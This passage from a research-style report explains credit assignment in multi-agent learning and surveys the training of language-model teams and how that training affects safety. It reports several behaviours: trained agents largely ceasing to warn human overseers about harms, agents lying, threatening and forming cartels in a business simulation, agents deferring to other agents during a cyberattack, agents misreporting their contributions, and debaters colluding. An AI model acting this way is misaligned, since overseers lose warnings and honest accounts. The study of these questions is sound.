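Dᵢ(a′) − Dᵢ(a) = G(a′) − G(a).

An agent can therefore raise its own reward only by raising the team's score, and both rise by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call rewards aligned in this way "factored". *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that the alignment holds whatever quantity a developer subtracts from G, as long as that quantity doesn't depend on agent i's action.

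The team's score is also factored when used as each agent's reward, but the difference reward Dᵢ removes much of the noise caused by teammates' actions. In the team of 101, Dᵢ is 1 after the useful action and 0 after the useless one, whatever the others do, so an agent needs to try each action only once to learn which is useful.

The next example shows how this works when several agents move at once. Three scouts can each visit one of three sites, worth 10, 6 and 2 points, and the team scores each visited site once, however many scouts are there. Scouts 1 and 2 are at the 10-point site and scout 3 is at the 6-point site. Scout 2 then tries the 2-point site just as scout 3 moves to the 10-point site.

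| | Team's score G | Scout 2's difference reward | Scout 2's reward if visitors split a site's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the moves | 16 | 16 − 16 = 0 | 5 |
| After the moves | 12 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 2 |

If scout 2 learned from G, its reward would fall from 16 to 12 and it would tend to go back, although scout 3 caused the drop. The move was useful because, if scout 2 had stayed, all three scouts would have been at the 10-point site and the team would have scored 10. The difference reward rises from 0 to 2, so scout 2 learns that the move helped.

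Splitting each site's value among its visitors also gives each scout its own reward, but that reward is misleading. Scout 2 gets 5 points for sharing a site with scout 1 and only 2 for covering a site alone. From the starting position, no scout can increase its share by moving, so the team's total stays at 16 when it could be 18.

Shares do at least add up to the team's score, unlike the three difference rewards, which at the start are 0, 0 and 6. The first two are 0 because either scout 1 or scout 2 could leave the 10-point site without any loss. Difference rewards measure how each agent's own choice affects the score, but using them to divide a prize would give scouts 1 and 2 nothing for covering the 10-point site.

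Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, tested these ideas with 60 simulated people who choose when to visit a bar. If x people come on a given night, their total enjoyment is

x · e^(−x/c),

which is highest when x equals c. When each person goes out one night a week, c is 3. The best plan sends three people to the bar on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a weekly total of about 6.6. Spreading everyone evenly gives about 3.5.

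The plan requires some people to accept the crowded night. If each person's reward is an equal share of the night's enjoyment, someone in the crowd of 42 gets almost nothing and could get 0.26 by joining a group of three, so people leave the crowd and the plan fails. Under the difference reward, joining that group earns −0.05, because a fourth visitor slightly reduces the night's total enjoyment, so the person stays in the crowd.

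Wolpert and Tumer ran six versions of the problem, in which people went out between one and six nights a week. Agents that learned from the team's score did poorly in all of them, even though that reward was perfectly aligned with the goal. The results for difference rewards depended on what "without i" meant. Comparing a person with someone who stayed at home worked fairly well, and comparing them with someone who took the average action worked well in all six versions. Comparing them with someone who went every night worked badly when people went out only one or two nights a week. In the one-night version, the stay-at-home comparison also needed less information than the team's score, because each person only had to know the attendance on the night they went.

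The choice of comparison matters more in larger teams. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent one faulty measuring device and had it decide whether to include the device in a group whose errors should cancel out. The best reward subtracted the average score over the actions the agent might have taken. With 1,000 agents, this reward beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty. A difference reward with a fixed comparison gained no more from the extra devices than random choice did.

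### Training together and acting separately

A developer can often use more information during training than the agents will have afterwards. In centralised training with decentralised execution, a training program uses information about the whole situation, perhaps from a simulator, but each agent learns a policy that needs only its own observations. The agents can therefore work without the program once training ends.

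Many of these methods estimate a value Q, the total future reward expected after an action. A joint value covers a combination of actions by the whole team, but there may be far too many combinations to compare. Ten agents that each have eight possible actions can combine them in more than a billion ways. An agent with a partial view also can't work out what to do from the joint value alone.

Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) assume that the joint value is roughly a sum. If hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far and aᵢ is its next action, then

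Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

Training works as follows:

1. Each agent's network estimates a value for each of its possible actions.
2. The training program adds up the values of the actions the agents took and compares the sum with the team's reward plus the value it expects from the next step onwards.
3. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the error.

No agent receives a reward of its own. After training, each agent takes the action to which it assigns the highest value. Because the joint value is the sum of the agents' individual values, these choices also maximise the joint value.

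Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player tasks in small mazes. In one game, Fetch, the team gets 3 points when either agent picks up an item and 5 when either delivers one. The networks learned to separate these events, so each agent's value rose shortly before its own delivery. Over the seven tasks, VDN did much better than independent learners or the usual kind of central learner. But in a version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network. A shared network with a label to tell the agents apart learned the task perfectly.

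A sum is often too simple. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, require only that the joint value never falls when an agent's own value rises:

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

A separate "mixing" network learns to combine the agents' values in ways that can vary with the situation. The program keeps the network's weights at zero or above, which guarantees that the condition holds. Each agent can then choose its own best action and the choices will still fit together, provided the condition suits the task.

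A small game shows the effect of the extra freedom. One agent first chooses between two reward tables. In the safe table, the team gets 7 whichever actions the agents take. In the other, the team gets 8 if both agents take action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN can only represent the second table as a sum of one value per agent. If the agents try all four pairs of actions equally often, the closest sum (by least squares) gives 6.5 for the pair whose true reward is 8. Since 6.5 is less than 7, the agents choose the safe table. In Rashid and colleagues' experiment, VDN estimated 6.51 for that pair and its agents got 7, while QMIX estimated 8.00 and its agents got 8.

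Rashid and colleagues also ran tests on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit and all of them share a reward for damaging and defeating the enemy. Independent learners never won consistently. VDN matched QMIX when the team was eight identical soldiers, but QMIX was clearly better when the team had different types of unit. Its agents learned to block the enemy's close-combat units with their own while their long-range units fired from safety. On the two maps with the largest mixed armies, VDN did worse than a simple rule of continually attacking the nearest enemy.

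QMIX can't represent a task exactly if an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The scouts have this problem when they all choose at once, because each scout's best site depends on where the others are going. QMIX can approximate such a task, often more closely than VDN, but the agents may then choose actions that don't work well together.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

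Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use central training to estimate something close to a difference reward. Their method, COMA, trains one "critic" network that sees the whole state s and estimates the joint value Q of the team's actions. The critic judges agent i's action by its advantage over the alternatives:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) · Q(s, a with b in place of aᵢ).

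The sum runs over every action b open to the agent, and πᵢ(b | hᵢ) is the probability that its current policy takes that action. COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the value that agent i would get on average, called the counterfactual baseline, so the developer doesn't have to remove the agent or choose a default action for it.

Suppose scouts 1 and 3 are at the 10-point and 6-point sites, scout 2 is equally likely to go to any of the three sites, and Q is the team's score. The team scores 16, 16 or 18 if scout 2 goes to the 10-point, 6-point or 2-point site, an average of 16⅔. Going to the 2-point site therefore has an advantage of 1⅓, and the other choices have an advantage of −⅔. If scout 3 moves to the 10-point site, the scores become 10, 16 and 12, and the 2-point site has an advantage of −⅔. COMA then slightly discourages going to the 2-point site, which the difference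 reward encouraged, because the 6-point site is now free and would have been better. Both methods rank scout 2's options in the same order, since each method subtracts the same amount from every option's score.

The baseline reduces noise without changing what the agent learns on average. Training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. Averaged over the agent's possible actions, a baseline B contributes

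−B · Σ πᵢ ∇ log πᵢ = −B · ∇ Σ πᵢ = −B · ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the rate of change as training adjusts the network. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum never changes.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on the original StarCraft, with agents that could see only a small area. The table gives the average percentage of battles won. Separate learners and a central critic without the counterfactual baseline each had two versions, and the table shows the better one for each.

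| Units | Separate learners | Central critic alone | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

Across the four battles, the central critic added about 16 percentage points to the win rate of separate learners, and the counterfactual baseline added another 7. Giving the training program a view of the whole battle therefore helped more than comparing each action with its alternatives. In the battle with mixed units, COMA still did worse on average than agents that followed a rule of moving into range and attacking one enemy at a time.

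Rashid and colleagues argued that a fully centralised critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. Foerster and colleagues thought the main obstacle to larger teams was getting many agents to explore together.

Introductions to the field, such as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still explain these methods, but researchers have kept looking for better ones. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) aims to extend QMIX beyond the tasks its condition allows. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) uses the core, which in game theory is the set of ways to divide a group's payoff so that no subgroup would do better on its own. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) uses rewards for individual agents and graphs of how the agents depend on each other.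 Some researchers have begun to apply credit assignment to teams of language models.

### What better credit can't fix

Even a perfect difference reward does not remove bad equilibria. When one agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by the same amount as the team's score, so if no single agent can improve the score, none has an incentive to change its action. The scouts avoid this problem because whenever two of them share a site, another site is empty, and one of them can raise the score by moving there. In the climbing game, however, a team stuck at 7 would stay there. Foerster and colleagues likewise prove only that COMA converges to a local optimum. Agents that have learned to work well together may also fail with new partners.

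Developers can steer agents towards a better result by adding rewards for progress. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping, a way of adding such rewards that provably leaves the equilibria unchanged. Shaping can improve what the agents learn, but the developer must already know something about the task.

The method also depends on a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A simulator can replay a situation with a different agent removed each time, but this takes one extra simulation per agent. Foerster and colleagues note that StarCraft, like the real world, doesn't allow exact replays. COMA instead uses its critic's estimates, which may be wrong, particularly for actions the team has rarely tried.

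Removing an agent may not give a useful comparison. If the sepsis program needs all eight modules to run, G(all without i) is zero for every coder, so each coder's difference reward is the team's score, with all its noise. The developer could replace each module with a simple stand-in or an earlier version, but the bar tests show how much the choice of replacement can matter.

Agents also influence each other. Suppose scout 2 stays behind and radios scout 3 that scout 1 has already covered the 10-point site, so scout 3 goes to the 6-point site. The team scores 16. If the developer removes scout 2 and leaves the others where they are, the score is still 16, so scout 2 gets no reward for its message. But without the message, scout 3 would have gone to the 10-point site and the team would have scored 10, so scout 2 should get 6. Wolpert and Tumer's general formula accounts for this by also resetting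 everything the agent affected. They think a rough estimate of those effects is often enough. But one agent's effects could be hard to trace in a team of language models that read each other's messages and files.

Any mistake in G carries over into each agent's reward. If G for the news recommender counted only views, the coder that did most to promote popular false stories would earn the largest difference reward, and the reward's lower noise would help it learn to do so faster.

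A good reward also doesn't give an agent any understanding of the goal. Each agent in the bar tests stored only seven numbers, its estimates of the reward for each possible action. The agents could learn to spread themselves usefully over the week without representing a crowd or anyone's enjoyment. Language models can represent such things, but we can't tell from a difference reward, or any other reward, which goal they have learned.

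## What training language models in teams has achieved

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built teams from already trained language models and changed only their instructions or organisation. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on the results of teamwork. Their teams finish long tasks faster than a single agent and often score higher, although much of the higher score comes from doing more computation. Most of this training rewards only success at the task. In the most detailed test of how such training affects safety, agents kept refusing to do harm, but in two of three scenarios they almost stopped warning people about it.

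### Training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoids most of the credit assignment problem by training only one member of the team. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "agent swarm" whose orchestrator learns while its sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Moonshot reasoned that a correct final answer doesn't prove that every sub-agent worked well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed.

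The orchestrator's reward is

result + λ₁ · (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ · (share of sub-tasks finished).

The extra reward terms are meant to prevent two failures. In what Moonshot calls serial collapse, the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first will probably score better alone, so it may never get the practice it needs. Rewarding it for starting sub-agents solves this but encourages it to start many unnecessarily, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The reward for finished sub-tasks discourages that. An orchestrator could still collect both rewards by handing out easy sub-tasks, but the weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end it is rewarded only for the result.

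Moonshot also limits how long the swarm can take. It counts "critical steps", adding up over the stages of a task

orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent.

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps. The stage takes 21 critical steps, the orchestrator's one plus the longest sub-agent's 20. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, each sub-agent needs 10 steps and the stage takes 11. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a pointless job would not reduce the number of critical steps.

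On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single Kimi K2.5 agent. But a single agent scored 74.9% when it could discard old material as its context filled up, so most of the swarm's advantage may come from giving each agent less to read. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Critical steps measure time rather than total computation, so these results don't show how the swarm would compare with a single agent that used as much computation.

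Moonshot kept this design for its next model. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes it as freezing the players and training only the coach. This limits what the training can do for safety. An orchestrator could learn to write a constraint into every sub-task if its reward depended on the constraint, but the frozen sub-agents can't learn to flag the omission when the orchestrator leaves it out.

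### Training every agent on the team's result

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning trained every agent without trying to work out what each had contributed. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, gives each a role, and can dismiss them. All of them run on the same network, share files and a message board, and can read the full record of what any teammate has done.

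Training works by comparing attempts. Teams make 16 attempts at the same task, and the training program compares the total reward R of each attempt with the average R̄ of the group. In its simplest form, the advantage of an attempt is

A = R − R̄.

The program then makes everything the agents wrote in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If a team scores 60 when the average is 50, a specialist that spent the whole time on a broken module is reinforced as much as the one that did the work. Over many attempts, this can still teach useful habits, because they appear more often in good attempts than in bad ones.

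There was already some evidence that training on a team reward alone can work well enough, despite the reasons the previous section gave why it should work poorly. Zarov and colleagues point to studies of StarCraft battles in which agents that shared one network and learned only from the team's reward did as well as those using specialised credit-assignment methods. Their own training method needed large batches of attempts, and they doubt that it would be enough on its own for teams of hundreds of agents.

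They also had to push the model to use a team. A CEO that hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed lost points in proportion to the shortfall. Each attempt had a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five, so that agents working in parallel could earn more before time ran out. Doing nothing can look attractive in tasks where a team can lose points, so the researchers left out attempts that earned no reward. Moonshot and General Reasoning both found that rewarding results alone might not be enough to produce teamwork. Because of the penalty, the number of specialists a CEO hires is poor evidence of how many it needs.

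The teams became better organised over 200 steps of training. When building software, they shifted from giving each specialist its own component to having one agent write most of the program while others tested and reviewed it. The share of teams with at least one review rose from 40% to 67%. The share of attempts in which specialists planned or offered help to a teammate rose from about 10% at the start to nearly 60% near the end.

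Some of these habits might have helped the sepsis team, whose coders often finished their modules without running the whole program. But the agents learned these habits because they raised the score, so a lead engineer who cares about the finished program will look for missed sepsis cases only if those cases lower the score.

### Rewarding particular agents and messages

Other researchers divide the credit more finely. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups attempts by agent and by turn, so that the training program compares similar attempts. Comparing a coder's first message with a tester's second would be of little use in judging either, because they respond to different prompts. Accuracy on planning tasks rose to between 96.0% and 99.5%, compared with 14% to 47% for the single-agent baseline. It rose by about 4 to 8 points on coding and 9 to 18 on maths.

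The training method MAGRPO gives agents joint credit by comparing groups of their attempts, but each agent acts on its own after training. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) reports that MAGRPO's developers tested it on collaborative writing and coding tasks. MAPoRL, which trains models through discussion, offers some evidence that joint training matters. According to Zarov and colleagues, its developers found that models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately.

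*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards individual parts of a message. One model plays every member of a team, and each member has different information. At each turn the model writes several possible messages from the same briefing and conversation, and the training program scores them all but sends only one, chosen at random. A message might contain a useful fact, a repetition and a question, so the program rewards the useful fact separately from the rest. It also scores requests for information and the answer each member would give privately.

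Training a model to ask questions addresses the hidden-profile problem, in which facts stay with one agent. Asking was the hard part to train. Early on, the model rarely came up with a useful question, so there was little good behaviour to reward, and the researchers added a few examples for it to imitate.

Few training methods still assign credit to individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 papers and other sources up to May 2026. Only one of them explicitly estimated how a result would have changed without a particular message. None trained the decision of when to stop, which matters for safety because a team should sometimes stop before it finishes its task. Zhang chose the sources by hand and doesn't claim the collection is complete.

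Finer credit can also encourage agents to misrepresent their work. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that agents may exaggerate their work, or hide it so that others can't claim it, if their reward depends on how much they seem to have contributed. An exact difference reward would give them no reason to do this, since claiming credit doesn't change the team's score. The problem arises when contributions are estimated by a judge that agents can fool. A shared reward like General Reasoning's is a crude training signal, but no agent can gain by taking credit from a teammate.

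### How much of the gain is extra computation

A team of nine agents can write far more than one agent in the same time, so it might do better only because it does more work. Zarov and colleagues tested this by comparing the team with two alternatives. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) as the team. In the other, eight agents each tried the whole task without communicating, and a copy of the same model chose the best answer. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

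| Test | Single agent | Team with up to eight specialists | Single agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| IMO-ProofBench (advanced maths proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (research) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

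On the tests where the team beat an ordinary single agent, a single agent that wrote as much as the team achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Across 14 tests, the team's average score was less than a point higher than the eight separate agents' average. Teamwork helped most when a job had to be divided or its results combined. On BrowseComp-Internal, trying eight times and recognising a good answer worked better than teamwork.

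The clearer benefit was speed. The team took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount of text, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents, whose time depended on the slowest one. These times are calculated and exclude delays from busy servers.

Learning to work as a team also seems to have mattered. Avalon-M1-Mini, the trained model, scored 3.6 points higher on average in a team than alone. Two other models, not trained with this team software, scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower in a team, but they may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation. Zarov and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train a single agent for as long on the same tasks, so nobody knows whether that would have produced an equally good model.

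Evidence from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is similarly mixed. Zarov and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained it on the team's result, plus a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes its team experiments as preliminary. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) used the model on eight tasks to compare teams of ten agents with equal numbers of agents working separately. Teams led on three tasks, though on one of these they led by only 2% once 100 agents were working. The two groups tied on three tasks. Separate agents led by about a point on another, and on the last they led until both groups reached the maximum score.

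### What happened to safety during training

A team that learns only from its results might become less careful about everything else. To test for this, Zarov and colleagues put ten versions of Avalon-M1-Mini, saved at different points in training, into three invented situations, 30 times each.

In the first situation, agents could take control away from a committee of humans, but none of the 2,400 did. In the second, agents acting as engineers came under pressure to sign a doctored safety report, and at least 99% refused. The third recreated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Other agents urged those being tested to join in, but none did.

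Their willingness to tell anyone varied more. The table shows the share of runs in which agents reported the problem to the people responsible for oversight. For the safety report, it shows the share of engineers who did so.

| Situation | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | 100% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Doctored safety report | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |
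| Joining a cyberattack | 77% | 0–3% | 0% |

The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in nearly every run up to step 180, but the share fell to 70% by step 200. Refusing is enough if every agent refuses, but if a few go ahead, people will find out in time only if another agent tells them.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. This is plausible, since a report takes time and the team was working to a deadline. But a single agent trained on the same tasks might also have stopped reporting. Without that comparison, the decline could be a side effect of reinforcement learning in general rather than of training in teams.

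The training did not make the agents better at cooperating in every situation. In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between "hare", which had a guaranteed payoff, and "stag", which paid more but only if at least six of them chose it. After training, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents talked more about the risk that others would not join in, but not more about their own interests. Their concern was reasonable, because if each agent independently chooses stag 56% of the time, the chance that at least five of an agent's seven partners do so is only about one in three.

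Rules made cooperation more stable. In a game where agents could pay into a common fund, they contributed 81% of their money halfway through training but 31% at step 150. When they could punish those who contributed little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Training on a shared reward seems to have taught the agents to cooperate when it benefits them, which is narrower than learning to want the group to do well.

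### Training a team on a safety goal

At least one study has included safety in the reward. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains a pair of agents to answer users. One writes the reply, the other gives feedback on it, and both receive a reward for the same outcome. The pair learned to give fewer unsafe answers and refuse fewer harmless requests, without becoming less helpful in general.

This shows that a shared reward can teach safer behaviour as well as better performance. But the task is much simpler than running a project. Both agents work on the same short reply, so neither can lose track of the overall task. The feedback agent also learned to work with one particular partner, and the researchers leave it to future work to train one that can help any partner.

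The larger projects have mostly measured task success. Zhang's survey lists no direct or indirect safety work for MAGRPO, MAPoRL or ReMA, a method that trains language models to plan their own reasoning. *Dr. MAS* (2026) presents a method for making team training more stable and warns developers not to treat that method as a safety mechanism by itself. None of the task-performing teams described here was trained with a reward for following an ethical or safety constraint on the whole system. Zarov and colleagues tested for safety but did not train for it, and say they intend to try rewarding agents for reporting problems.

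A useful next experiment would be to train teams on tasks such as the sepsis program, rewarding them when the program catches enough cases, and then test them on a different kind of constraint. A team that had learned only to avoid missing sepsis would fail this test, but one that had learned to check how the finished system affects people might pass. Researchers could compare the trained teams with untrained teams that have a safety lead and a safety document, since those already do well on the sepsis task.

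### What developers train and test for

Developers can't know whether a model follows Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec when it interacts with other agents unless they test it in that setting. Anderson found few signs of such tests in the system cards that developers publish with new models. In August 2026, he listed only Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses, and some basic tests of multi-agent capability for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

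Anthropic added larger team tests to its system card for Opus 5.5 in September. Zarov and colleagues describe one test that gave teams of up to 100 agents 24 hours for a task. Larger teams scored higher, but each additional agent helped less. In another test they describe, a team of 100 agents formalising mathematics organised itself into two levels, with about a dozen agents leading the others. These tests measure what a team can do, and a team that does well on them could still drop an ethical constraint.

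Training a model to deal with other agents can also have side effects. Anderson describes how Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude then lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed the behaviour on this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

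OpenAI had the opposite problem. According to Anderson, the company believes that training models to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator played an important part in making its agents defer to one another before the attack on Hugging Face. A model that learns to do what an orchestrator asks may also learn to do what other agents ask. That would also fit Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, in which coders noticed harm but kept to their assigned work. Developers therefore have to teach sub-agents to accept most instructions from other agents and recognise the few they should refuse, which can't be done by making them more or less cooperative in general.

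### Organic alignment

*Align to flourish*, from the company Softmax, proposes "organic alignment", in which agents that depend on one another come to share the goal of the whole group's healthy development. Softmax thinks training agents to follow instructions or rules is the wrong starting point. It bases its proposal on the body, where liver and muscle cells do different jobs but all serve the organism. Together, the cells form a new individual with goals of its own.

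Softmax calls the usual approach hierarchical, because somebody decides what the AI should do and the AI obeys. Its main objection is that this fails when the person or the rules at the top are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes smarter than the people in charge. It claims that agents that align themselves with a group would get better at doing so as they become more intelligent.

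Softmax plans to start with simple game-like worlds in which small groups of agents learn their roles through reinforcement learning. If that works, each group becomes a larger agent, and these larger agents learn to form groups. Softmax hopes to repeat this until the agents can join a group that includes people. *Align to flourish* is a statement of aims and reports no experimental results. Its examples from biology show that separate living things can come to act as one, but evolution can't design from the top down, so its failure to use hierarchical control is weak evidence about whether engineers should.

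Emmett Shear, a founder of Softmax, accepts that organic alignment can fail in its own way. In a discussion on Twitter, he compared hierarchical failures to coups and organic ones to cancer, since each agent has to keep aligning itself and any of them can go wrong. By this analogy, a group needs something like an immune system as well as cooperative members. A critic replied that this works only if defence isn't much harder than attack, because otherwise one AI that escapes the group's control might do more damage than the others can repair.

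The critic also asked whether the agents would come to value cooperation for its own sake or only because it benefits them. Avalon-M1-Mini gives some reason to worry, although General Reasoning was not testing Softmax's theory and the agents had a CEO. They shared a network, depended on one another and received one collective reward, and they learned to help their teammates. Yet they cooperated less in the stag hunt and, in two of the three safety scenarios, largely stopped reporting to the humans outside their team. Agents can serve their own group without protecting outsiders, just as cells can serve one body without protecting others. For organic alignment to protect people, the agents would have to count them as part of the group, and Softmax leaves that step until last.

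## Whether better coordination makes a system safer

Softmax hopes that groups of agents will come to act as one. Such a group would probably get more done, but that makes it safer only if it is doing the right thing, and agents can coordinate just as well when their shared objective is wrong. General Reasoning's agents, for example, got better at helping each other while they largely stopped reporting some problems to people outside the team.

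Coordination might also change a group's goal. Several agents with limited goals could start to behave like one agent with a goal that none of them has individually.

### How members can add up to a new agent

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed:

- it understands that it is part of the world and affects it;
- it considers a wide range of plans, including long ones;
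- it judges plans by their outcomes;
- it takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future;
- it is united behind the plan it thinks best;
- it changes the plan when circumstances change.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and Ngo sees no reason why they all have to be in one neural network. One agent might propose plans, another predict their results, and another choose between them. The group might be very goal-directed even though no single agent would be.

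Ngo thinks this is more likely if developers train the agents mainly to cooperate. Competition during training would make the group less united, but it brings a different danger, because each agent may learn to seek influence to beat the others. Humanity came to dominate the planet without a common plan, as many individuals each tried to expand their own influence a little.

Whether the agents are specialised also matters. If a group consists of copies of one agent, developers might be able to predict how goal-directed the group will be by examining the original. A group of specialists could be much more goal-directed than any of its members, so examining the members one by one would reveal less about the group. But developers might be able to use a few of the specialists safely without the rest.

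Ngo wrote this in 2020 without experiments to support it. General Reasoning's results give some reason to doubt that joint training reliably unites a group, since its agents became less willing to rely on each other in the stag hunt. A goal-directed group also isn't necessarily dangerous. Ngo points out that a highly goal-directed AI might never seek power if its goal was to remain subordinate to humans.

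### A test for whether a group is one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose counting a group as an agent if treating it as a rational agent with a goal successfully predicts what it does. The members don't have to share that goal, or even know about it.

Ngo would probably find this too loose. He objects to definitions based on behaviour because almost any behaviour maximises something. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that anything at all can count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it changes its behaviour when something else in the system changes. They also require the description of the group as an agent to keep working when someone intervenes in the system:

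1. Build a detailed model that includes every member and what it is trying to achieve.
2. Build a simpler model in which the whole group is one agent with a proposed goal.
3. Change something in the detailed model, such as the reward for an outcome, and make the matching change in the simpler one.
4. Check that both models now predict the same behaviour. If they do so for every change of this kind, the group acts as one agent with that goal.

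Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for AIs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither tries to obtain rewards.

Suppose the actor can press button A or button B. Button A opens a red door 20% of the time and button B opens it 70% of the time. Otherwise a blue door opens. There is a reward behind the red door 90% of the time and behind the blue door 10% of the time. An accurate critic predicts these average rewards:

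- for A, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26;
- for B, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The actor presses B. If someone swaps the rewards behind the doors, the predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor presses A. The pair makes the same choices as a single agent that maximises reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the probabilities are.

This matters for safety because an inspector who examines the two parts separately could miss the goal. Under a standard method for analysing incentives, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have an incentive to influence which door opens, but the pair clearly does. The developers intended the goal in this case, but in another system they might not have. For example, Eric Drexler's network of specialised services is meant to be a safer alternative to one powerful AI, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that its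 safety depends on the services not forming an unwanted agent.

A shared goal isn't enough to turn two agents into one. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, but only 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. When each agent makes the best reply to what the other is doing, they can get stuck choosing 0, much as the team in the climbing game got stuck at 7. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1, so the pair fails the test. The pair passes if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Their goal is the same in both cases, so it is better coordination that makes them one agent.

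### How to work out what a group wants

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried to recover a group's goal from its behaviour. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country chooses how much to pollute, and each citizen values the result by

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers assumed that each country was an agent with a goal of the same form but with its own unknown numbers. They changed the citizens' preferences many times, used the resulting pollution levels to estimate what each country seemed to want, and then predicted the effects of 500 new changes. The table compares the average error with that of a simple forecast that pollution would stay the same.

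| How each country decides | Error when treated as an agent | Error of the simple forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises its citizens' total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The countries in the top two rows behave very much like agents. This was certain in advance for the top row, because the sum of the citizens' formulas has the same form as each formula. Countries ruled by a random citizen don't behave like agents with stable goals, although random outcomes are hard for any model to predict. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the differences came from the decision rule. This supports the view that structure matters, at least for whether a group has a goal of its own.

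Nobody has run this test on a team of language models, although Jørgensen and colleagues suggest it. A developer could try it on the sepsis team by varying the cost of treatment and the stated harm of a missed case. If one fixed trade-off between money and lives predicted how the finished program changed, the team would be acting as one agent, and the developer would know roughly what it valued. But different goals can explain the same behaviour, so the estimate would be trustworthy only for situations similar to those tested.

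Showing that a group is not an agent would also be useful. Some safety proposals have two AIs argue opposing sides of a question to help a judge find the truth. This fails if the debaters secretly work together. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy stays fixed whatever else in the system changes. They call this a simple first example, and the theory will have to cover members that adapt before it can give much assurance about debate.

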